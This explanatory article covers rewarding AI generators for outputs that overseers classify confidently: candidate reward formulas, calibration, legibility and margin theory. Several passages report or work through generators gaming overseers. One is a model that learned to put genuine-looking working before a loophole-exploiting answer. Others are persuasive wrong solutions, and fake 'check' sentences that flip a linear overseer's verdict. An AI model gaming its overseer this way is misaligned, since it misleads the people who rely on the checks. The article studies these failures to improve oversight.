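# Training AI systems to produce outputs that overseers can classify confidently

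## What is ease of classification, and how does it differ from being correct?

Most AI systems that write answers, code or plans have a checker, which may be a person or a second model, that sorts their outputs into acceptable and unacceptable. Often the checker cannot tell which an output is. Developers can try to build a better checker. They can also train the AI system to produce outputs that are easier to sort. This training makes ease of classification a separate target from correctness.

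The *generator* is the system that writes the outputs, and the *overseer* is the person or model that classifies them. In a simple example, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, had a large language model write solutions to grade-school word problems and a much smaller model mark them. In the main runs, the small model was pretrained with about a thousandth of the compute used for the large one. The researchers also paid 75 people to mark solutions, giving them 45 seconds for each.

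The *acceptance score*, written v, is the probability, from 0 to 1, that an overseer assigns to an output being acceptable. (Kirchner and colleagues call it "convincingness".) A v of 0.97 is a near-certain yes, 0.03 is a near-certain no, and 0.5 means the overseer is undecided. *Confidence* is the distance between v and 0.5 in either direction, so 0.97 and 0.03 indicate equal confidence. It doesn't depend on whether the verdict is right, which causes most of the difficulty with this kind of training.

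### One problem, four solutions

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a companion article for general readers, includes a problem about the age of Shawna's father. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. Both correct and incorrect solutions to this problem can be easy or hard to classify.

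| | Overseer confident | Overseer unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Output right** | "3 × 3 = 9, so Shawna is 9. 5 × 9 = 45, so her father is 45." | A long solution that reaches 45 by several tangled routes |
| **Output wrong** | "3 × 3 = 9, so Shawna is 9. 5 × 9 = 36, so her father is 36." | "3 × 5 = 15, so Shawna is 15. 5 × 15 = 75, so her father is 75." |

Training does produce tangled solutions. Kirchner and colleagues trained one generator purely on whether its final answers were right. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each question in multiple ways and its solutions grew longer. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. People marking these solutions became slower and less accurate, and according to OpenAI they made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised solutions. Their accuracy fell most on questions the generator could not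 reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

In the bottom row, anyone who knows the nine times table rejects the 36 at once. The 75 is harder to reject because every multiplication in it is correct. The mistake is using 5 where the question calls for 3, so a hurried reader has to go back to the question to find it. Both wrong answers come from OpenAI's article, which gives no acceptance scores for them, so their places in the table are illustrative. Those places also depend on the overseer, since a weak enough one might accept the 36.

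The bottom-left cell needs splitting, because an overseer can confidently reject a wrong output or confidently accept it. Rejecting the 36 is what oversight should do. Another problem from Kirchner and colleagues illustrates confident acceptance. Two flatmates are splitting the cost of painting rooms of 600, 300 and 250 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The generator's solution correctly adds the areas to 1,150 but divides by 400 and gets 3.25. It explains that nobody can buy part of a gallon, rounds up to 4 gallons, and sets up a small equation to arrive at $100 each. The verifier gave this solution a high score, although the quotient is really 2.875, so the flatmates need 3 gallons and owe $75 each.

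That is a *confident error*, a wrong verdict given with high confidence. Confidently rejecting a good solution is also a confident error, but confidently accepting a bad one is usually worse. An unsure overseer has reason to check again, and a rejected solution at least stays out of use, but the paint bill is accepted without another check. The paint solution's author was instructed to mislead, but a generator can produce misleading solutions without such instructions. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model partly for a monitor's approval, and it learned to put genuine-looking working before an answer that exploited a loophole.

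A second overseer may not help much in catching the first one's confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a test on 84 cases where one judging model had made its most confident errors. Other language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, about twice as many as if their mistakes had been independent. Some of this may be a matter of taste, since human raters had disagreed on many of the cases, but the models also repeated the error in cases where the raters were unanimous.

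### Calibration and legibility

Two other properties are easy to confuse with confidence, and both of them bring the truth back in.

An overseer is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that the verdicts it gives at 90% are right 90% of the time. Language models acting as judges tend to be overconfident, according to *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025). *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) measured how often three Qwen3.5 models gave a randomly chosen correct verdict a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.32 and 0.49, so they were, if anything, more confident in their wrong verdicts.

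Calibration alone also doesn't guarantee that an overseer's confidence will help find its mistakes. An overseer that is right on 70% of cases and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which 30% it got wrong. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of models that check citations, describes confidence as "useful only if it separates correct verdicts from wrong ones". Calibration also depends on both the overseer and the set of outputs it judges. Training the generator changes those outputs, so the results of a calibration test done before training may no longer hold afterwards.

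*Legibility* is how well a given reader can tell from an output whether it is right. If a legible solution contains a mistake, the reader sees it and rejects the solution. The paint solution was easy to read but, in this sense, illegible to its verifier. Researchers do not all use the word this way. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) lists several competing definitions, including whether a person can follow the text at all. It adds its own measure, which is whether a weaker model can reach the answer after seeing part of a stronger model's reasoning. Across 12 reasoning models, this measure had a weak negative correlation with the model's own accuracy (−0.39). Continuing an argument is a different skill from catching an error in one, so this is only indirect evidence about marking.

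In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) address this more directly by measuring how often a rater judges an answer correctly after reading its explanation. A plain average would be misleading, because if a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts everything scores 90% without catching any errors. So they sorted the answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether a rater had judged it correctly before seeing any explanation, and weighted the groups equally, which gives a rater who accepts everything a score of 50%.

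On this measure, better models did not produce answers that were easier to judge. Training after the initial stage raised the accuracy of one model, Tulu 3.1 8B, by 0.56 on grade-school problems (on a scale from 0 to 1) but barely changed the rater's score. After supervised training on example answers, reading the model's explanations led the rater to catch 72% of the wrong answers it had accepted on sight. This fell to 60% after a further stage of training on preferences between answers. Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on five benchmarks and found that the most accurate tended to rank among the lowest for ease of judging. They suspect that smoother prose removes cues that reveal errors, which fits the results but is a conjecture. The raters were small language models, and they agreed only moderately with the 19 students who served as a check.

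### Why anyone would want easy outputs

If correct outputs are not automatically easy to judge, a developer who wants both qualities has to ask for both. The most basic reason to want outputs that are easy to judge is that overseers are often weaker than the generators they check. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, start from the premise that less capable systems must be able to check the outputs of more capable ones. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was enthusiastic about the results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he still wrote of what mathematicians could do "if and when" they understood the ideas in them. A proof-checking program can settle whether a formal proof is valid without anyone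 understanding it, but no such program exists for most outputs that people care about, such as medical explanations or business plans.

Even capable overseers also run short of time. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, notes that AI is making papers easier to produce, while refereeing them is still a lot of work. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, a polemic against the October release, go further and predict that people will not have enough attention to separate signal from noise. A reader can reject their view of the release and still accept that papers can be produced faster than people can referee them.

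Part of the interest in confidence is that it saves human reviewers time. When a model does the first round of checking, it can settle the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to people. *Calibrating LLM Judges* gives this as a main use of calibrated judges. Suppose a service produces 10,000 outputs a day and the model is unsure about a fifth of them. At 45 seconds each, those 2,000 cases take people 25 hours to review. If training the generator cuts the unsure share to a twentieth of outputs, the review takes a little over six hours. The service saves this time even if the newly confident verdicts are wrong, so time saved is a poor measure of success.

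### How training against a score changes the writing

Developers usually do this training by reinforcement learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The generator writes several answers to a prompt, a reward function scores each one, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, without any information about why they scored well. A penalty for straying too far from the starting model keeps the generator's language coherent. With an all-or-nothing reward, this works only if the generator already produces good answers occasionally. In one test, a model that produced a target phrase about 3.5% of the time learned to produce it reliably, but a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. Rewards with partial credit avoided this problem. An acceptance score gives partial credit,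 since a solution that raises the overseer's score from 0.4 to 0.5 gets a higher reward. Training on it should therefore be able to reach outputs that the generator would hardly ever have written before, and those could be clear proofs or plausible-sounding mistakes.

The reward also pulls other things along. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s measure how strongly an output shows some trait, such as an assured tone, and let T be the average of s over everything the generator writes. Let ω be the factor by which one training step changes an output's probability. For a trait that anyone can read off the output itself, the change in T is

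ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance between being reinforced and having the trait. If 40% of solutions have an assured tone and a step makes each of those 1.2 times as likely, the share rises to 48%, even though no one asked for assurance. Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small model doing arithmetic with a user's hint in the prompt. The reward depended only on the right answer. The model's tendency to follow wrong hints still shifted during training, and the equation closely tracked the shift.

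If an AI system is trained with an overseer's acceptance score as its reward, any trait that goes along with acceptance will become more common. Some of these traits are useful, such as ordered steps and written-out calculations, which make mistakes easier to see. But a confident tone and a patient restatement of the question also win acceptance, and they can accompany a wrong answer as easily as a right one. Over a long training run, the system may learn to pursue acceptance more directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) argues that tracking what the grader wants is a reliable way to get a high score under almost any reward function.

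If developers reward an AI for producing outputs that overseers classify confidently, does oversight improve, or does the AI shift toward outputs that overseers confidently misclassify?

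## What exactly should the generator be rewarded for?

A developer can turn "reward outputs that the overseer classifies confidently" into several different formulas, and they pull the generator in different directions. Let v be the acceptance score, as before, and let c be 1 if an output is correct and 0 if it isn't. There are five main candidates:

- *Acceptance* is v itself.
- *Confidence* is |2v − 1|, which runs from 0 when the overseer is undecided to 1 at either extreme. Negative entropy, v log v + (1 − v) log(1 − v), is an alternative that ranks outputs in the same order.
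- *Signed margin* is (2c − 1) × log(v / (1 − v)). The logarithm is the log-odds of acceptance, and the factor in front flips its sign when the output is wrong.
- *Log score* is log v for a correct output and log(1 − v) for an incorrect one. In both cases it is the log of the probability that the overseer gave to the truth.
- *Gated acceptance* is v for a correct output and a fixed penalty, here −1, for an incorrect one.

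The table applies them to four outputs, using natural logarithms. The scales differ, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.

| Output | v | Acceptance | Confidence | Signed margin | Log score | Gated acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and clear | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 2.94 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Right and obscure | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.60 | 0.55 |
| Wrong and obvious | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 2.94 | −0.05 | −1 |
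| Wrong and persuasive | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | −2.94 | −3.00 | −1 |

Under plain confidence, the persuasive error, the obvious mistake and the clear right answer all receive a reward of 0.90. Acceptance gives the obvious mistake almost nothing, but the persuasive error still ties for the highest reward and receives more than the obscure right answer.

Rewarding plain confidence can also train the generator to make correct solutions look worse. Suppose a correct but tangled solution scores 0.45, so the overseer leans slightly against it. Lowering that score slightly would increase the reward, and raising it slightly would reduce the reward.

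The signed margin ranks the persuasive error last, as it should. But the obvious mistake scores 2.94, the same as the clear right answer and far more than the obscure right answer. A generator that can solve a problem but can't explain the solution well would get a higher reward for an absurd answer. The log score has the same flaw. Both formulas measure only whether the overseer's verdict is right, which it is when the overseer rejects nonsense, so both need a separate reward for correctness. Adding 3 points for a correct output changes the signed-margin column to 5.94, 3.20, 2.94 and −2.94, which is the order most people would want.

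### Paying for obvious mistakes

The flaw comes from using the log score to reward a generator. The log score is a scoring rule, a formula for grading a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Scoring rules are normally used on forecasters who can't affect the outcome, such as weather forecasters, but a generator chooses its own output and so can choose an outcome that is easy to forecast.

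One option is to reward the generator for how well the overseer can forecast something the generator can't change. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) had the language model Llama 2 7B write a paragraph on a topic. A second model, standing in for a reader, used the paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related trivia question. The reward was the log of the probability it gave to the true answer. An absurd paragraph does badly because a reader who recognizes that it is absurd still doesn't know the answer. Human readers' forecasts were much better calibrated with the model trained this way than with one trained only for factual accuracy, and at least as accurate.

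In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) deliberately kept the symmetry. They gave the top rank both to right answers that a simulated listener accepted and to wrong answers that it rejected. Right answers that the listener rejected ranked next, and wrong answers that it accepted ranked last. They then trained several models on pairs of answers ranked this way. The models did not start giving absurd answers. Mistral-7B gave no usable answer to about 25% of trivia questions, up from under 1%, often because it responded with some form of "I don't know". When it did answer, it was about as accurate as before. Five people then judged just under 80 answers from each version, leaving out questions they could answer themselves. They accepted 17 wrong answers from the trained model and 32 from the original, and rejected 7 right answers from the trained model and 6 from the original.

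That result is encouraging for a reward with a known loophole, but the training method may explain it. Training only compared answers that an untrained model had already written, so deliberately absurd ones were probably rare. Reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the generator as it changes, so it has more chances to reward answers that exploit the loophole.

How large does the bonus for correctness have to be? Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, answered this for a model that states its own confidence in its answers. Their algebra carries over to an outside overseer if that overseer's score equals the chance p that the output is right. With a bonus of λ for a correct output, the expected reward under the log score is

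λp + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

An answer that is certain to be wrong (p = 0) scores exactly 0. With a bonus of λ = 1, that is higher than the score of any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. With λ = 5, it is higher only than the scores of answers with less than about a 2% chance. Damani and colleagues proved that no finite bonus removes this problem completely, because the log score has no lower limit. A large bonus limits the problem to answers that are very unlikely to be right, but on hard problems the generator may have no better ones.

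They replaced the log score with the Brier score, which is −(v − c)² in the notation used here. The Brier score never falls below −1, so a correctness bonus of 1 is enough. The expected reward then simplifies to p², which always rises with the chance of being right. On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, a model trained this way got 62.1% right, compared with 63.0% for a model trained on correctness alone. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03 for the first model and 0.37 for the second. The correctness bonus and the confidence term can therefore be combined, at least when the model is judging itself.

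### When the generator doesn't know the answer

Gated acceptance looks like the best of the five in the table. In their theoretical analysis, Kirchner and colleagues set two conditions for a reward: any correct solution earns more than any incorrect one, and among correct solutions, the more convincing earn more. Gated acceptance meets both when the generator is trying to help. The reward that worked best in their experiments broke the first condition for solutions with below-average scores. Neither condition covers how convincing an incorrect solution should be.

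This matters because a generator often doesn't know whether its answer is right. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the generator can choose how persuasively to write it up. Under gated acceptance, the expected reward is 0.6v − 0.4, which rises with v, so the generator does best by being as persuasive as possible. The same is true if the answer has only a 10% chance of being right, when the expected reward is 0.1v − 0.9. Training on this reward therefore encourages overselling, even though every wrong answer incurs a penalty.

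The signed margin fails in a different way. If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, the expected reward is 0.2 times the log-odds, so the generator again does best by pushing v towards 1. At 40% the sign flips, and the generator does best by pushing v towards 0. In both cases the overseer ends up nearly certain, even though the answer's chance of being correct is close to 50%.

Under the log score, the expected reward is 0.6 log v + 0.4 log(1 − v), which peaks at v = 0.6. The Brier score peaks there too. Statisticians call scoring rules with this property *proper*. Of the rewards considered here, only these two reward the generator for conveying its uncertainty to the overseer. They also produce more outputs with middling scores, which is a drawback if the aim was to have fewer. A developer who wants confident verdicts and honest doubt needs a generator that is right more often or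 explains its outputs better.

### Extreme scores and caps

Log-odds have no upper limit, so the reward keeps growing as v approaches 1. Raising v from 0.5 to 0.9 adds about 2.2 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 0.9 to about 0.988. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) works out how strongly this affects the generator.

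Training usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The ideal result is then to multiply each output's original probability by e^(u/γ), where u is the reward and γ is the strength of the penalty, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. With γ = 1, if the reward for a good output is the log-odds of the overseer's score v, the multiplier is the odds, v / (1 − v), which is 99 at v = 0.99 and 999 at v = 0.999. If two good outputs with these scores started out equally likely, the second would end up about ten times as likely as the first. If the reward is log v instead, the multiplier is v, and the ratio is only 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such outputs apart. If it can't, most of the tenfold shift comes from noise in the overseer's scores.

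If m is the signed margin, the log score is −log(1 + e^(−m)). This levels off at 0 when the overseer is confidently right, and falls almost in a straight line when the overseer is confidently wrong. The log score therefore softly caps the reward for making a correct overseer more certain, but doesn't cap the penalty for making a mistaken overseer more certain.

If a developer caps the signed margin at 3 and −3, pushing v beyond about 0.95 earns no extra reward, and any correctness bonus above 6 puts every right output ahead of every wrong one. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) uses a bounded reward of this general kind. The generator reasons about which of two images people preferred, and a frozen second model, the listener, reads the reasoning without the final answer. The generator gets 0.5 for choosing the right image, plus half of any probability above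 0.5 that the listener gives to that image. The listener's part can't exceed 0.25, so it can't make up for a wrong choice. Adding it improved accuracy over a strong baseline, including on unfamiliar data.

The shape of a cap matters a good deal. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a small Gemma model against a learned reward. Another model then compared its answers with those it gave before this training, so that 50% would mean no change. After one pass through the data, these were the win rates, adjusted for answer length:

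| Treatment of the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Left as it was | 0.1% |
| Clipped at one standard deviation either side of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid curve proposed by Wang and colleagues | 47.6% |
| S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, centred on a reference answer's reward | 70.8% |

The clipped version probably failed because its ceiling rose along with the rewards. The log-sigmoid curve's poor performance is harder to explain, since the curve did well in Wang and colleagues' experiments. This discrepancy suggests that the results depend on the set-up. Fu and colleagues also found that their S-shaped curve helped less with a training algorithm that doesn't use a critic, a network that predicts future rewards. Part of the benefit may therefore come from steadier training rather than from making the overseer harder to fool.

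A cap limits how far the generator pushes a score but doesn't change the direction. The persuasive error in the table already scores 0.95, so it would still receive the maximum reward under a capped version of plain confidence.

### Where true labels come in

A developer can compute acceptance and confidence from the overseer's score alone. The other three rewards also require c, so someone has to know which outputs are right. An overseer is less necessary when the right answers are known, but these labels are needed only during training. Kirchner and colleagues had known answers for all their training problems. One could hope that a generator trained this way would also write clearly on problems without known answers, but the researchers did not test this. They expect their method to be less useful where true answers are too hard or expensive to collect.

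Labels can also be wrong or incomplete. Damani and colleagues found that errors in automatic marking could destabilise training, so they kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers. Labels often cover only the final answer, so a solution in which two mistakes cancel out counts as correct. Gated acceptance then rewards the generator for making that faulty reasoning convincing.

Rewards that don't need labels are appealing because they work on any question. Anwar and colleagues, for example, treated a reward for a monitor's correct verdicts as a benchmark, because it requires true labels, and proposed a capped reward that doesn't. Some researchers have gone further and let the generator act as its own overseer. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), the only reward is negative entropy, averaged over the model's predictions for each successive piece of text, so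 the reward rises as the model becomes more certain of what comes next.

Rewarding a model for its own confidence can work. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), this reward is informative only when the model already gives useful probability to good solutions and its confidence tracks correctness on the questions at hand. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues tested longer runs by rewarding a small Qwen model for agreeing with its own most common answer. At first it did as well as a model trained on the true answers, or better. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Nearly all the settings they tried ended in decline, and even the most stable ones collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

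They also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for certainty about its own text. On 22 of them, the model merely became surer of the answer it had initially favoured, whether or not that answer was right, as one would expect from a reward that pushes a score of 0.45 towards 0 and a score of 0.55 towards 1. The amplification was not always harmful. Training on problems where the model's favoured answer was mostly wrong still led it to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong, and training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse.

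*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) reports that after a few updates under an entropy reward, one weak model produced the same character whatever the prompt, which made its output perfectly predictable. An outside overseer would reject such output, so it offers some protection that self-judgement lacks. But the overseer has its own blind spots, and rewarding the generator for the overseer's confidence depends just as much on that confidence tracking the truth.

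### Three ways to raise confidence

Suppose the generator's outputs used to score about 0.55 and now score 0.95. There are three possible reasons the overseer has become more confident.

The generator may have *clarified* its output, making the same claims in a form that is easier to follow. For example, it might replace a tangled calculation of the age of Shawna's father with two short lines of multiplication.

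It may have *switched* to different content that is easier to judge. Sometimes this is an improvement, as when a programmer picks a standard method over a clever one. Sometimes it loses information. Band and colleagues noticed that their models made more claims that were correct but less precise. One biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne hedged most of the details of his career and was certain only that he had had a profound impact on Formula 1 cars. Few readers would dispute that, and few would learn much from it. (This tendency also appeared in a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so the reward can't be the whole cause.)

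Or the generator may have *exploited* the overseer, by moving to outputs that the overseer confidently misjudges.

A reward without labels can't distinguish clarifying from exploiting. If a clear restatement and a polished error both score 0.95, any formula that depends only on v rewards them equally, whether it squares the score, caps it or uses entropy. A developer could make the reward depend on the text as well, for instance by penalising an assured tone or consulting a second model. That amounts to building a better overseer. Far fewer errors may fool it, which would be a real gain, but the reward still couldn't distinguish those errors from clear restatements.

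The generator's behavior will depend on which strategy is easiest for it to find. If it has the right answer and a muddled explanation, clarifying may take only a small change. If it has no right answer to clarify, it can raise its score only by switching or exploiting. The danger is therefore greatest on problems that are too hard for the generator, and a good average result on easier problems could hide it.

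Labels solve part of this. An exploit has c = 0, so a reward that uses c can penalise it. But a safe platitude is both correct and easy to accept, so labels don't distinguish clarifying an output from switching to a different one. To tell these apart, a developer has to compare the new output with the old one. Kim and Lee do this by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite the solutions, with a penalty if the rewritten version has a different final answer. On 1,024 test problems, the rewriting model kept the original answer 99.8% of the time. This check requires no labels, since it only compares two answers. But it doesn't stop the model from rewriting a wrong solution persuasively, so Kim and Lee also use the true answer. When the original solution is wrong, they penalise the rewriting model for an above-average score from the verifier.

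## What does a wide margin tell an overseer?

The ordinary theory of classification, in which wide margins go with fewer mistakes, is about training a classifier. It makes rewarding a generator for widening the overseer's margin sound sensible, but in that case the developer is training the system whose outputs the classifier judges.

The simplest classifiers draw a straight line between two classes. Suppose an overseer judges solutions to word problems by two counts: a, the number of calculations a solution writes out, and b, the number of results it checks. The overseer computes

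f = 3a + 4b − 5

and accepts the solution if f is positive, so the boundary is the line 3a + 4b = 5. Real overseers are much less crude, but the arithmetic is easier to follow here.

Let y be +1 for an acceptable solution and −1 for an unacceptable one. The *functional margin* is y × f, which is positive when the verdict is right. If the overseer converts f into an acceptance score with the standard logistic formula, v = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), then f is the log-odds of acceptance and the functional margin equals the signed margin. A correct solution with three calculations and four checks has a functional margin of 9 + 16 − 5 = 20.

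The functional margin depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling 3a + 4b − 5 to 6a + 8b − 10 leaves the boundary and the verdicts unchanged but doubles every functional margin. For this reason, lecture notes from Stanford call it "not a very good measure of confidence" for a linear classifier. The *geometric margin* avoids this problem by dividing by the length of the weights, which is √(3² + 4²) = 5 for the original formula. The result is the distance from the line, so the point (3, 4) is 4 units away under either formula (20/5 or 40/10).

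The point (300, 400) scores 2,495 and lies 499 units from the line, so it is far more convincing than (3, 4) by either measure. But a solution that uses 300 calculations and 400 checks on a grade-school problem may resemble nothing in the overseer's training data. If so, its score comes from applying the linear rule in a region where the overseer has no evidence.

### Support vector machines and the hinge loss

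Many lines may separate the same two groups of training points. A *support vector machine* picks the line farthest from its nearest training points. To find it, the algorithm fixes the scale so that the nearest points have a functional margin of 1. Their distance from the line is then 1 divided by the length of the weight vector, so the shortest weight vector gives the widest gap.

The nearest points are the *support vectors*, and they alone determine the line. Removing any other training point doesn't move the line, which still classifies that point correctly. So in a test that leaves out one point at a time, only support vectors can be misclassified. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) quotes a bound based on this idea. For cleanly separable data, the expected error on new points is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training points.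 The paper reports ratios as low as 0.03 on real problems.

Most real data can't be separated cleanly, and finding the line with the fewest mistakes is computationally intractable in general. Cortes and Vapnik instead let points fall short of the required margin, at a price that grows with the shortfall. In its simplest form, this price is now known as the *hinge loss*. For a functional margin m, it is

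max(0, 1 − m).

Training minimises the total hinge loss plus a penalty on the length of the weights. For the example overseer, the losses are:

| Solution (a, b) | Score | Distance from line | Loss if acceptable | Loss if unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −2 | 0.4 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 3 |
| (3, 4) | 20 | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| (300, 400) | 2,495 | 499 | 0 | 2,496 |

Once a point's margin reaches 1, its loss is zero and a wider margin can't reduce it further. An acceptable solution that scores 2,495 therefore affects the line's position no more than one that scores 2. If wider margins kept increasing the reward, training could tilt the line to push easy points even further away, at the expense of difficult points close to it. The penalty on the weights also rules out the trick of doubling them to widen every functional margin, because doubling the weights quadruples their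 squared length.

Like the log score, the hinge loss is a one-sided cap, but it isn't proper. The score that minimises the expected hinge loss at a point is 1 whether 60% or 99% of the solutions there are acceptable. So a support vector machine's score can't be read as a probability, even on the kind of data it learned from.

### Why wide margins go with fewer errors

Some of the best-known evidence for wide margins comes from *boosting*, which trains a series of simple classifiers and combines their votes. Each classifier concentrates on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. *Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) reports a letter-recognition test in which five decision trees voting together made no mistakes on the training data. Yet as the number of trees grew from 5 to 1,000, the error rate on new letters fell from 8.4% to 3.1%.

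Their explanation is that the votes were becoming less close. They defined an example's margin as the weight of votes for the right letter minus the weight for the wrong letter with the most votes. After five rounds, 7.7% of training examples had a margin below 0.5, and after 100 rounds none did. When margins are wide, a rough approximation of the classifier classifies nearly all examples the same way. There are relatively few rough classifiers, so one that fits a lot of data is unlikely to have done so by luck.

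*Margin bounds* make this precise. Let S(γ) be the share of n training points whose margin is at most γ. For a linear classifier with weights of length 1 and inputs no further than 1 from the origin, a theorem from Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, gives

true error ≤ S(γ) + 4/(γ√n) + (8/γ + 1) × √(ln(4/δ) / 2n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. In words, the error rate on new points is at most the share of training points with narrow margins, plus an allowance that shrinks as the sample grows and as γ widens.

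With γ = 0.2, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 training points, the allowance is 0.81, which makes the bound nearly useless. With a million points it is 0.08, and doubling γ to 0.4 lowers it to 0.04. But a larger γ also raises S(γ), so the bound is most helpful when few training points lie near the boundary.

The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The training points are independent draws from a single distribution, and new points come from that same distribution.
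- The training labels come from the same source as the labels that define an error. If hurried people supplied them, the bound limits disagreement with hurried people.
- The weights and inputs have limited size.
- Someone fixed γ before looking at the data.

Even when all of these hold, the bound concerns the average over new points and guarantees nothing about a particular output with a wide margin. It also uses signed margins on training points with known labels, but an overseer looking at a new output sees only the size of the score.

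The limit on input size matters for the point (300, 400), which is 500 units from the origin, compared with 5 for (3, 4). *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) states that if inputs can lie up to a distance R from the origin, γ/R replaces γ in bounds of this kind. Extending the guarantee to points as far out as (300, 400) makes R a hundred times larger, so keeping the same allowance requires about 10,000 times as many training points.

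Schapire and colleagues considered their own bounds too loose for practical predictions. They also mention an experiment by the statistician Leo Breiman in which every training margin increased and the error on new data still rose. That data set had only 351 examples, too few for the theory to guarantee anything. For linear classifiers, Larsen and Schalburg have since proved a bound that matches the known worst case up to a constant factor. When real classifiers do much better than this bound, their data must be easier than the worst case.

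### A wide margin as stability

A margin also indicates how much an input can change before the verdict does. If a score changes by at most L for each unit of distance, L is a *Lipschitz constant* of the score. A score of size m then can't change sign within a distance of m/L. The example overseer has L = 5, so the verdict on (3, 4) stays the same within 20/5 = 4 units, which is exactly the point's distance from the line.

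For a neural network, m/L usually understates the true distance, because L describes the steepest change anywhere. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid L, but it is usually so large that the guaranteed distance is tiny. Researchers therefore build networks from layers whose constants are at most 1. This is harder to do with attention layers, which most language models use.

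An overseer can tell little about a classification's stability from the size of its score without knowing L, the maximum rate at which the score can change as the input changes. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) points out that training for larger score margins doesn't necessarily move the boundary further from the inputs, because the score may change rapidly near the boundary. A score of 20 guarantees that the classification won't change if the input moves by less than 4 units when L is 5, but by less than only 0.1 units when L is 200.

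Unlike the margin bound, the stability guarantee applies to individual points and doesn't depend on where they came from. It holds for (300, 400) just as it does for (3, 4). But it guarantees only that the verdict stays the same. If a model is confidently wrong about an input, Brau and colleagues write, "it remains confidently wrong throughout a neighborhood" of that input.

Stability can be a fault when the outputs are written. Changing "5 × 9 = 45" to "5 × 9 = 36" alters two characters and makes a correct solution wrong. An overseer whose verdict is stable under two-character edits gives both solutions the same verdict, so it must be wrong about one of them. Stability is useful for changes that don't affect whether a solution is correct, such as a different font or an extra space, but counting edited characters doesn't distinguish these from changes that do.

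### Moving the classifier and moving the data

A support vector machine can widen a margin by moving the decision boundary while the labelled points stay fixed. Training a generator against a frozen overseer can also widen it, but does so by moving the points. The formula for f doesn't show which process widened the margin.

A wrong solution with one calculation and no checks scores −2, and the overseer rightly rejects it. If the generator adds three sentences that look like checks but don't verify anything, the score rises to 3 + 12 − 5 = 10 and the overseer accepts the solution, which is still wrong. Its functional margin falls from 2 to −10. If the generator had instead corrected the mistake and added three real checks, the score would also have been 10.

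The margin bound doesn't cover this case because its first assumption, that new points come from the same distribution as the training points, no longer holds. The bound does cover a support vector machine, which looks at the training points and then picks the line that gives them wide margins, because it holds for every line in the family at once. It is looser as a result. No similar bound can hold for every choice of points, because the overseer's training record would look exactly the same whether all solutions with 300 calculations and 400 checks were right or all of them were wrong.

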